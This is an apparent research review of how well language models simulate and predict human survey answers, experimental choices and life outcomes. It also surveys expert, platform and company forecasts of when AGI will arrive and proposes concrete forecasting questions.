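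Predictions can improve even when their accuracy is only weakly linked to general ability. Among the controlled models, the error for Myanmar fell steadily as compute grew. This may be because training on more web text teaches a model more about Myanmar, while getting better at mathematics or programming does not. If so, the content of a model's training data matters more for forecasting opinion in Yangon than its position on general leaderboards.

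On behavioural experiments, Ziems and colleagues expect scale alone to bring no improvement on at least a third of the tasks. In a slot-machine game where playing one machine reveals something about the payoffs of the others, the error didn't fall as compute increased. On seven other tasks, the error was a poor guide to accuracy, so reducing it may not produce more correct predictions. The appendix adds five tasks on which the fall in error was too small to distinguish from chance, and two of these are among the seven. By this stricter count, compute was weakly linked to error, or error to accuracy, on 11 of the 22 tasks.

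For some uses, though, "no improvement" is too pessimistic a summary of the seven tasks. Suppose 70% of people take a certain gamble. An older model gives each person a 55% chance of taking it, and a better model gives each a 70% chance. Both models predict that everyone will take the gamble, so their accuracy is the same, but the better model gets the share of takers right. That kind of improvement would help an insurer estimate how many customers will choose a policy, even if it didn't help predict which customers will.

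Ziems and colleagues looked for what the lagging tasks have in common. Some require people to carry a lesson from one problem to another, or to learn several tasks in turn without forgetting the first. Others involve unusual groups, such as people with schizophrenia, or measure attitudes to risk, which can change in the same person from one session to the next. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results and often based them on a comparison of two experiments.

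The researchers tested one alternative explanation, that small models couldn't pick up the tasks from the instructions and earlier choices in their input. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and checked whether the larger ones then did better on five of the lagging tasks. They did on one, a study of students' patience and willingness to explore, but the largest models had no reliable advantage on the other four. On two tasks where larger models had done better before, they still did after the same training, so too little training data probably doesn't explain the failures.

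### SimBench

The second study, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), covers many more kinds of question and includes commercial models. It combines 20 datasets, whose participants come from more than 130 countries. Models predict how a group's answers split over the options in questions about moral dilemmas, gambles, political opinions, personality and how funny a joke is. The main test has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and a second has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people in a certain age range.

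The score compares a model's forecast with one that gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model's forecast / distance of the equal forecast)

Distance here is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the shares. If real answers split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a forecast of 60, 25 and 15 is 10 points away and the equal forecast is 16.7 points away, so the score is 40. (Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly.)

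The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, did about as well as that example, with a score of 40.8. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored under 20, and ten did worse than the equal forecast. Claude's forecasts were on average 19 points from the real split, whereas a repeat survey of a thousand people would typically be two or three points away.

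Scores rose with size in most model families, but by less and less for each added parameter. These are the results for three families after training to follow instructions:

| Family | Score at each size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.2 (8), 16.6 (70), 28.4 (405) |
| Qwen2.5 | −12.0 (3), 6.4 (7), 20.8 (14), 23.8 (32), 27.6 (72) |
| Gemma 3 | −1.9 (4), 18.6 (12), 18.3 (27) |

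Qwen gained 14 points when its size doubled from 7 to 14 billion parameters, then only 7 more from a fivefold increase. Gemma stopped improving at 12 billion. Llama gained about 15.5 points per tenfold increase in size between its two largest versions. At that rate, a score of 90 would require an impractically large model, roughly 10,000 times the size of the largest Llama. Claude's 12-point lead over the largest Llama suggests that other things matter too, such as training data and methods, but Claude may also be larger, since Anthropic hasn't published its size.

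Models predicted stated opinions better than they predicted choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Several of the best models did worse than the equal forecast on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, perhaps because developers train them not to express such views. Naming a specific group also made the forecasts worse, especially when the group was defined by how religious its members are, which lowered scores by 10 points. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so this drop is close to a worst case.

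Across eight of the models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. With so few models, the margin of error for the mathematics correlation runs from slightly negative to nearly 0.9. But in a different set of models, Ziems and colleagues also found that accuracy in predicting people was more closely associated with knowledge than with programming or multi-step reasoning. If this pattern holds, the large advances in mathematics and code in 2026 are weaker evidence of better predictions of people than equal advances in general knowledge would be.

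### Training models to follow instructions

Hu and colleagues compared how well 13 base models and their instruction-trained versions forecast people's answers. Training a model to follow instructions raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agrees. The gain shrank steadily as people's answers became more divided, and on the most divided questions the training made forecasts worse. For a question with two options, the effect changed from gain to loss at a split of about 76 to 24.

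The cause is probably that different stages of training reward different things. When a model learns from web text, its error rises if it gives too little probability to anything people write, so it learns to cover the whole range. Later training rewards the best response, so the model learns to concentrate on that. Hu and colleagues estimate that better instruction-following raised the average score by 6.5 points and that the narrower range of answers lowered it by 1.7.

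Centaur, by contrast, preserved the range of divided answers but gained less overall. It scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-trained version of Llama. A smaller Centaur with 8 billion parameters scored 14.5, so size didn't help here. SimBench doesn't provide a person's earlier choices, which are the information Centaur uses best.

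How a researcher asks the question matters as much as which model answers it. A researcher can ask a model to answer as one person after another, or to estimate what share of people would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested both methods on American survey questions with six pairs of models. Base models were better at producing individual answers that add up to a realistic population, while instruction-trained models were generally better at estimating the shares.

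This explains why some studies find that newer chatbots predict people well and others find that the people they simulate are nearly identical. SimBench asked the instruction-trained models for percentages. When Hu and colleagues used the probabilities the same models assigned to each answer, many scored far below zero. The explanation also fits Vivalt's results, where GPT-6 Astra forecast treatment effects well when asked for the effect itself. An agency that wants to know how many people will accept an offer should therefore ask a current chatbot for the number rather than have it play a thousand customers.

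### Reasoning models

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which has greatly improved their mathematics and programming but made almost no difference to their predictions of people. In SimBench, more reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. Telling two other models to think step by step changed their scores by −1.4 and +0.3 points.

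Later tests mostly gave similar results. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) scored GPT-5 at 60.0 with minimal reasoning and 59.1 with a medium amount. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which answers generated with low, medium and high reasoning effort matched people's answers about equally often. The survey company Verasight compared synthetic answers with those of 1,500 American adults. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* that moving to GPT-5 with written reasoning, along with more information about each person, didn't reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points.

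Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes a model too deliberate, whereas people often follow a rule of thumb, such as buying the same brand of coffee every week without comparing prices. *OmniSimulator* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on the Kuaishou records of what people watched and bought. Reasoning gave several Qwen models little or no consistent gain on those records, and the models often wrote generic justifications without trying to work out the user's state of mind. If that is the problem, training models to reason about the particular person could still help.

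These tests measure only whether more reasoning improves a given model. Evidence on whether newer models are better overall is mixed. In the test of security and privacy attitudes, versions of GPT-5 scored only about three points higher on average than versions of GPT-4.1, and several small models beat larger ones from the same developer. But Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the newer models, led by nearly eight points on the part about behaviour. On the Kuaishou records, Chen and colleagues found that the open model GLM-4.7 beat GPT-5.2 by 41.5 to 39.1, so a strong general model isn't always the better predictor.

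The frontier models of late 2026 still have trouble simulating individual people. In one of Ye and colleagues' test studies, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each gave identical answers for all simulated participants in two of the experimental conditions.

### Has progress stopped?

Joon Sung Park of Simile said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that performance at simulating people no longer improves with model size, and that "we have sort of plateaued with current modeling paradigm". He argues that AI companies train their models to be rational and to solve problems with objective answers, while people are often irrational and differ in their tastes.

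Neither of the two large studies found a general plateau. The error in Ziems and colleagues' controlled models was still falling at the largest size, and SimBench scores were still rising in two of the three families in the table. However, both studies could have missed a recent plateau, because Ziems and colleagues tested only base models and SimBench tested nothing newer than the spring of 2025. Both teams also say that instruction training narrows the range of people a model simulates, which fits Park's explanation.

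The best evidence against him comes from his own academic work. When the interview-based twins of 1,052 Americans ran on Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o, their completeness on survey questions rose from about 32% to 50%. If nothing else changed between the two versions of the study, the better general model produced this substantial gain. The gain didn't extend to the economic games.

In Latent Space's *Simulation*, Park says that frontier models reach about 50 to 60% on the general population and sometimes only 20 to 30% on niche groups, and that customers are excited when Simile raises this to 85%. He doesn't name the tests. The 85% in his academic study was a normalised accuracy, on which guessing the most common answer gets 75%. If the frontier models' figures are plain shares of correct answers, the comparison makes the gap look much larger than it is. Park also has a commercial interest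 in frontier models having stalled, because Simile sells the alternative to them.

In the same interview, he reported an "early glimpse of scaling law" at Simile, with predictable gains from more compute and more training data about people, but he gave no curve or error rates. His report is compatible with his claim of a plateau, since it concerns a different kind of training. Published results suggest that such training helps most on the kinds of tasks it covered. Chiron led general-purpose models by about ten points in areas it had trained on and two points elsewhere, and Ziems and colleagues' fine-tuned models didn't improve with size on four of the five hardest tasks. To show that more data about people improves prediction of their choices in general, Simile would have to publish its curve for kinds of choices it had kept out of training.

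## Forecasts of general intelligence and of reliable prediction of people

Simile gives no date by which its model will predict behaviour "in any situation", and hardly anyone else has published a date for AI that reliably predicts what people choose. Thousands of people, however, have estimated when AGI will arrive. The estimates current in late 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, and much of that range is due to forecasters answering questions about different events.

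### Surveys of experts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. It asked some of the 2,778 participants in its 2023 survey when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the median answer as a 50% chance by 2047. The date in the 2022 survey was 13 years later. In 2023, AI Impacts asked other participants when machines will be able to take over every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

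An occupation consists of tasks, so the forecast for every occupation (2116) should be no later than the forecast for every task (2047). The 69-year gap can't reflect anything the researchers know about AI. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of writing and calculation, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and judges. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that other writers report the task figure far more often than the occupation figure, and it combines the two into one estimate. Readers who have seen only the 2047 figure have a one-sided idea of what the researchers said.

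*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest large survey. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures, as well as superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

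The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 2050 date for AGI is conditional. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition is met gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. The question's wording also makes the forecast dates later, because more than half of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, and people who accept the same facts already disagree about whether it does.

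### Forecasting platforms

About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The rules require a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges try to expose it using text, images and audio. It must also answer difficult questions in many subjects, write code, and assemble a model car from written instructions. The estimate has gone out and come back since early 2025:

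| Snapshot | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Metaculus, after 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | not shown |

A second Metaculus question, about a "weakly general" system, has easier conditions and omits the model car task. Its forecast was September 2027 when the harder question's was November 2030, so journalists citing Metaculus can give AGI dates about three years apart, depending on which question they use.

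Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money market that uses the harder Metaculus rules and gives an expected year of 2036. This conflicts with Metaculus less than it seems to, because an expected year is an average and the market's range extends to 2100, so a small chance of a very late date raises the average a lot. For example, a 90% chance of 2030 and a 10% chance of 2090 average out to 2036.

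AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects medians from both platforms. In June 2026 it showed a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035. It also showed 80% before 2039 but 78% before 2040. The chance cannot fall as the deadline moves later, so differences of a few points between such figures are not meaningful.

### Models of AI research

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses an explicit model to calculate when AI will reach unusually concrete milestones. An "Automated Coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top experts at virtually everything and can automate all white-collar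 work, which makes it the closest of the three to AGI.

The model originally used METR's time horizons. It estimated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would give an AI a horizon long enough for the Automated Coder, then simulated how much automated coding and research would speed up further progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any is. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If horizons double every four months, his change brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

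In August, the group added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method extrapolates uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no speed-up. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast as without AI in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in 18 months.

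The group's dates have moved a great deal, first later and then earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027, the single year they thought most likely, though their medians were later. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 at the time. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* shows that it moved to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 by January 2026, partly because of corrections to the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model had. But by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

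The largest jump came on 10 November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, they had put the chance of that much acceleration from AI by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

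They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold acceleration. Most of these results depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so they are less independent than they look. The low end of METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3, and a speed-up that small would remove most of the surprise.

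In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that forecasters shouldn't have needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

### Statements by company leaders

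Leaders of AI companies usually give a date without a range. The LessWrong user jessicata compiled many of their statements from 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave it a 50% chance of arriving within three years. His colleague Demis Hassabis said three to five years, but for a system that could come up with something like relativity from what Einstein knew, a much more demanding standard than most. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was quite likely within two or three years. Elon Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything would come by the end of 2026 "for sure".

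*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a table of forecasts from 2026, still lists Musk's forecast as the end of that year and Hassabis's as about a 50% chance by 2030. Both men have a commercial interest in early dates, which help them attract money and recruits. That is a reason to discount their forecasts but not to ignore them, because they have also seen unreleased models that the survey participants haven't.

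Forecasters of all kinds tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known individuals who had given at least two precise forecasts. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. They were all reacting to the same few model releases, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent estimates.

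### The track record

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but many smaller predictions can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table combines some of Todd's cases with others, including forecasts whose dates were too early.

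| Forecast | Made | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Dec 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Aidan McLau: an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem (60% chance) | 2024 | during 2025 | September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on the FrontierMath benchmark | Aug 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
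| Median expert: longest 80% time horizon | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025 | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | early 2025 | by September 2025 | not by then |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 2024 | during 2025 | no |

McLau's forecast for the mathematics problem was about nine months too early, and the median researcher's was about 28 years too late. The expert panel did better than the researchers, but its members disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

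Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows that even a careful forecaster can underestimate the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. Cotra set her median at 24 hours because progress might have sped up. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Each of these tasks takes people more than eight hours. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The November estimate of about a working week is above her original median but well below the new figure, so she may have overcorrected.

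Part of Todd's explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He and others put their forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast one continued. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours came from much the same compromise.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At the 75% rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. They were grading their own forecast, but Todd also rates it among the most accurate. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

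The failures of famous predictions are limited evidence about forecasting in general. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one success among the five forecasts it has settled, and the failures include the claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete. But the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, and jessicata warns that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to be those who expect a lot from AI.

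This record favours earlier dates for technical milestones, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing can expect rapid progress on them and still put AGI decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as an example. But it also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. The expert panel defines AGI in terms of work, where progress has been slower than in mathematics, so the panel's date may be less wrong than the researchers' 2054 was.

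### Forecasts about predicting people

None of these surveys and platforms includes a question about when AI will reliably predict people's choices. AI Digest's 123 forecasts include a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, an AI song in the charts and a country that legalises marriage to a robot, but none is about predicting choices. There seems to be no regularly cited market on the subject, though a small one may exist.

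The closest item on AI Digest's list is an 85% chance of superhuman persuasion by the early 2030s. Persuading people requires some idea of how they will react, but an AI could become very persuasive without ever being good at prediction. It could try an argument, watch the response and quickly switch to another, whereas a forecaster has to commit to one answer in advance.

Researchers and companies have expectations but don't attach dates to them. Ziems and colleagues expect simulation to overtake surveys for populations that web text covers well. Converting their compute multiples into years requires assumptions about how fast training runs grow and which models the multiples start from. Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, told The Debrief that the model "will only get better from here" (*Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). His team planned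 to quadruple the model's training data and include a wider range of people. That would probably help with the populations that Psych-101 covers poorly, but Binz didn't say what level of accuracy would count as success.

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's centre for foresight, takes the most pessimistic view. Its paper *Using AI to predict human behaviour may not work* argues that it might be impossible to make such predictions good enough for their benefits to outweigh their costs. Models learn from the past, so they miss new influences on behaviour, and they can't determine why someone acted differently from the forecast. The paper also points out that prediction can distract from finding a remedy. For example, researchers reduced missed court appearances by simplifying the wording of summonses, without having to predict who would stay away.

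This is a convincing warning about using predictions to decide what happens to individuals, which is the paper's subject, but it is much less convincing as a general limit. The harms the paper describes are wrongful investigations and families in debt, and a company that uses a simulation to choose between two advertisements causes neither.

### Why the two dates can differ

Reliable prediction could come before AGI, at least for some kinds of choice. A model that forecasts how a population will answer survey questions doesn't need to be able to write software or run a company. Chiron and the decision models are small or specialised, and they already beat leading general-purpose models on some tests of this kind. An insurer with records of ten million customers might predict renewals very reliably with an ordinary statistical model, years before people agree that AGI exists.

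Reliable prediction of people could also come long after AGI, since more intelligence doesn't supply missing data or make people's choices more consistent. Every AGI definition in these forecasts also compares AI with people, who are poor at some kinds of prediction about each other. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have to beat the best human experts at forecasting how a child's life will turn out. Even the best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge were not much better than predicting the average, so an AI could beat every expert and still be wrong about most of the unusual cases.

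The best argument for linking the date of AGI to the date of reliable prediction of people is that AGI could do the research such prediction requires. If AI can do all white-collar work, it can design questionnaires, interview a million people at once, run experiments and train specialised models on the results. Joon Park's two-hour interviews already used an AI interviewer. On this view, a general system might predict people badly at first and very well a year later.

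That seems right for survey answers and treatment effects, where the main obstacle is a lack of good data that researchers could collect in months. It is less plausible for what happens to people over years. Researchers can't collect five years of outcomes in less than five years, however clever they are, and people may refuse to share the records that would help most. AGI would also change what it was trying to predict. If it takes over office work, records of how people chose jobs, savings and courses in the 2020s will describe conditions that no longer exist, and forecasts based on them may get worse even as AI improves.

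A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 is therefore a reason to expect AI to predict opinion polls well around then or soon after, but hardly any reason to expect it to predict divorces well.

### Questions that forecasters could settle

Forecasters could estimate when AI will be able to predict people if someone wrote questions with clear rules. The basic question in these four is whether an AI system will meet the threshold by 31 December 2030, using forecasts that an independent group sealed before anyone collected the outcomes. The one about people's lives needs a longer deadline, with forecasts sealed by the end of 2030 and outcomes collected five years later.

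| Target | Data | Score | Threshold for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a group | 300 newly written survey questions in ten countries on four continents, with random samples of 1,000 people per country | Half the sum of the absolute gaps between forecast and real shares | Average of 4 points or less overall, and 6 or less in every country |
| Treatment effects | 100 preregistered randomised experiments, at least 40 of them measuring behaviour in ordinary settings | Mean squared error of standardised effects, with equal weight for each experiment | 60% lower than always predicting zero, and 40% lower on the 40 or more field experiments alone |
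| A person's next choice | 2,000 people in four countries making real purchases, donations, gambles, and choices of work shifts and appointments, all repeated two weeks later | Completeness, from the most common choice (0%) to people's own consistency (100%) | 50% on average, and 25% for every kind of choice |
| A life over five years | 10,000 adults in each of three countries, with job loss, separation, hospital stays, house moves and large falls in income | Mean squared error of the probabilities | 10% lower than a regression on age, sex, education and past outcomes, for four of the five outcomes in every country |

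If nobody runs a test, its question should be void. Otherwise "no" would mostly be a forecast that nobody will pay for the study.

The survey threshold is strict but achievable. Sampling error alone accounts for about two of the four points allowed. The best model in SimBench was off by 19 points, though SimBench's questions covered gambles and moral dilemmas as well as opinions. Because each country has a separate limit, good forecasts for Canada can't offset bad ones for Myanmar.

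In Vivalt's test, GPT-6 Astra's error in predicting treatment effects was already 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero, so the question on treatment effects is the most likely to resolve early. The main difficulties are the field experiments and the problem Vivalt had with scoring, since many results don't match the original plan clearly enough to score. To avoid the scoring problem, the organisers should fix the exact outcome and comparison for each experiment in advance. Forecasters should also give ranges that they expect to contain the result 80% of the time, and the question should resolve "yes" only if 75 to 85% of those ranges contain the result.

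If predicting the most common option is right 60% of the time and people repeat 80% of their choices, a model would need 70% accuracy on individual choices to reach 50% completeness. Digital twins running on Claude Opus 5.5 reach that level on survey questions, but they do no better than the average in games with real money. The question therefore uses only choices with real consequences. The model may see a person's interviews, surveys and unrelated records, but nothing from the five kinds of choice it has to predict.

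The 10% threshold for life outcomes is probably the hardest to reach, even though it looks low. If the simple regression has an R² of 0.05, a model needs about 0.145 to beat it by that margin, nearly three times as much. For evictions and job losses, the best Fragile Families entries had a total R² of about 0.05. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that in any group of at least 1,000 people with similar forecasts, the share who experience the event should be within four percentage points of the average forecast. Instead of waiting until 2035, researchers could run a version of the test on old records, but only with a model whose training text ends before the outcomes begin.
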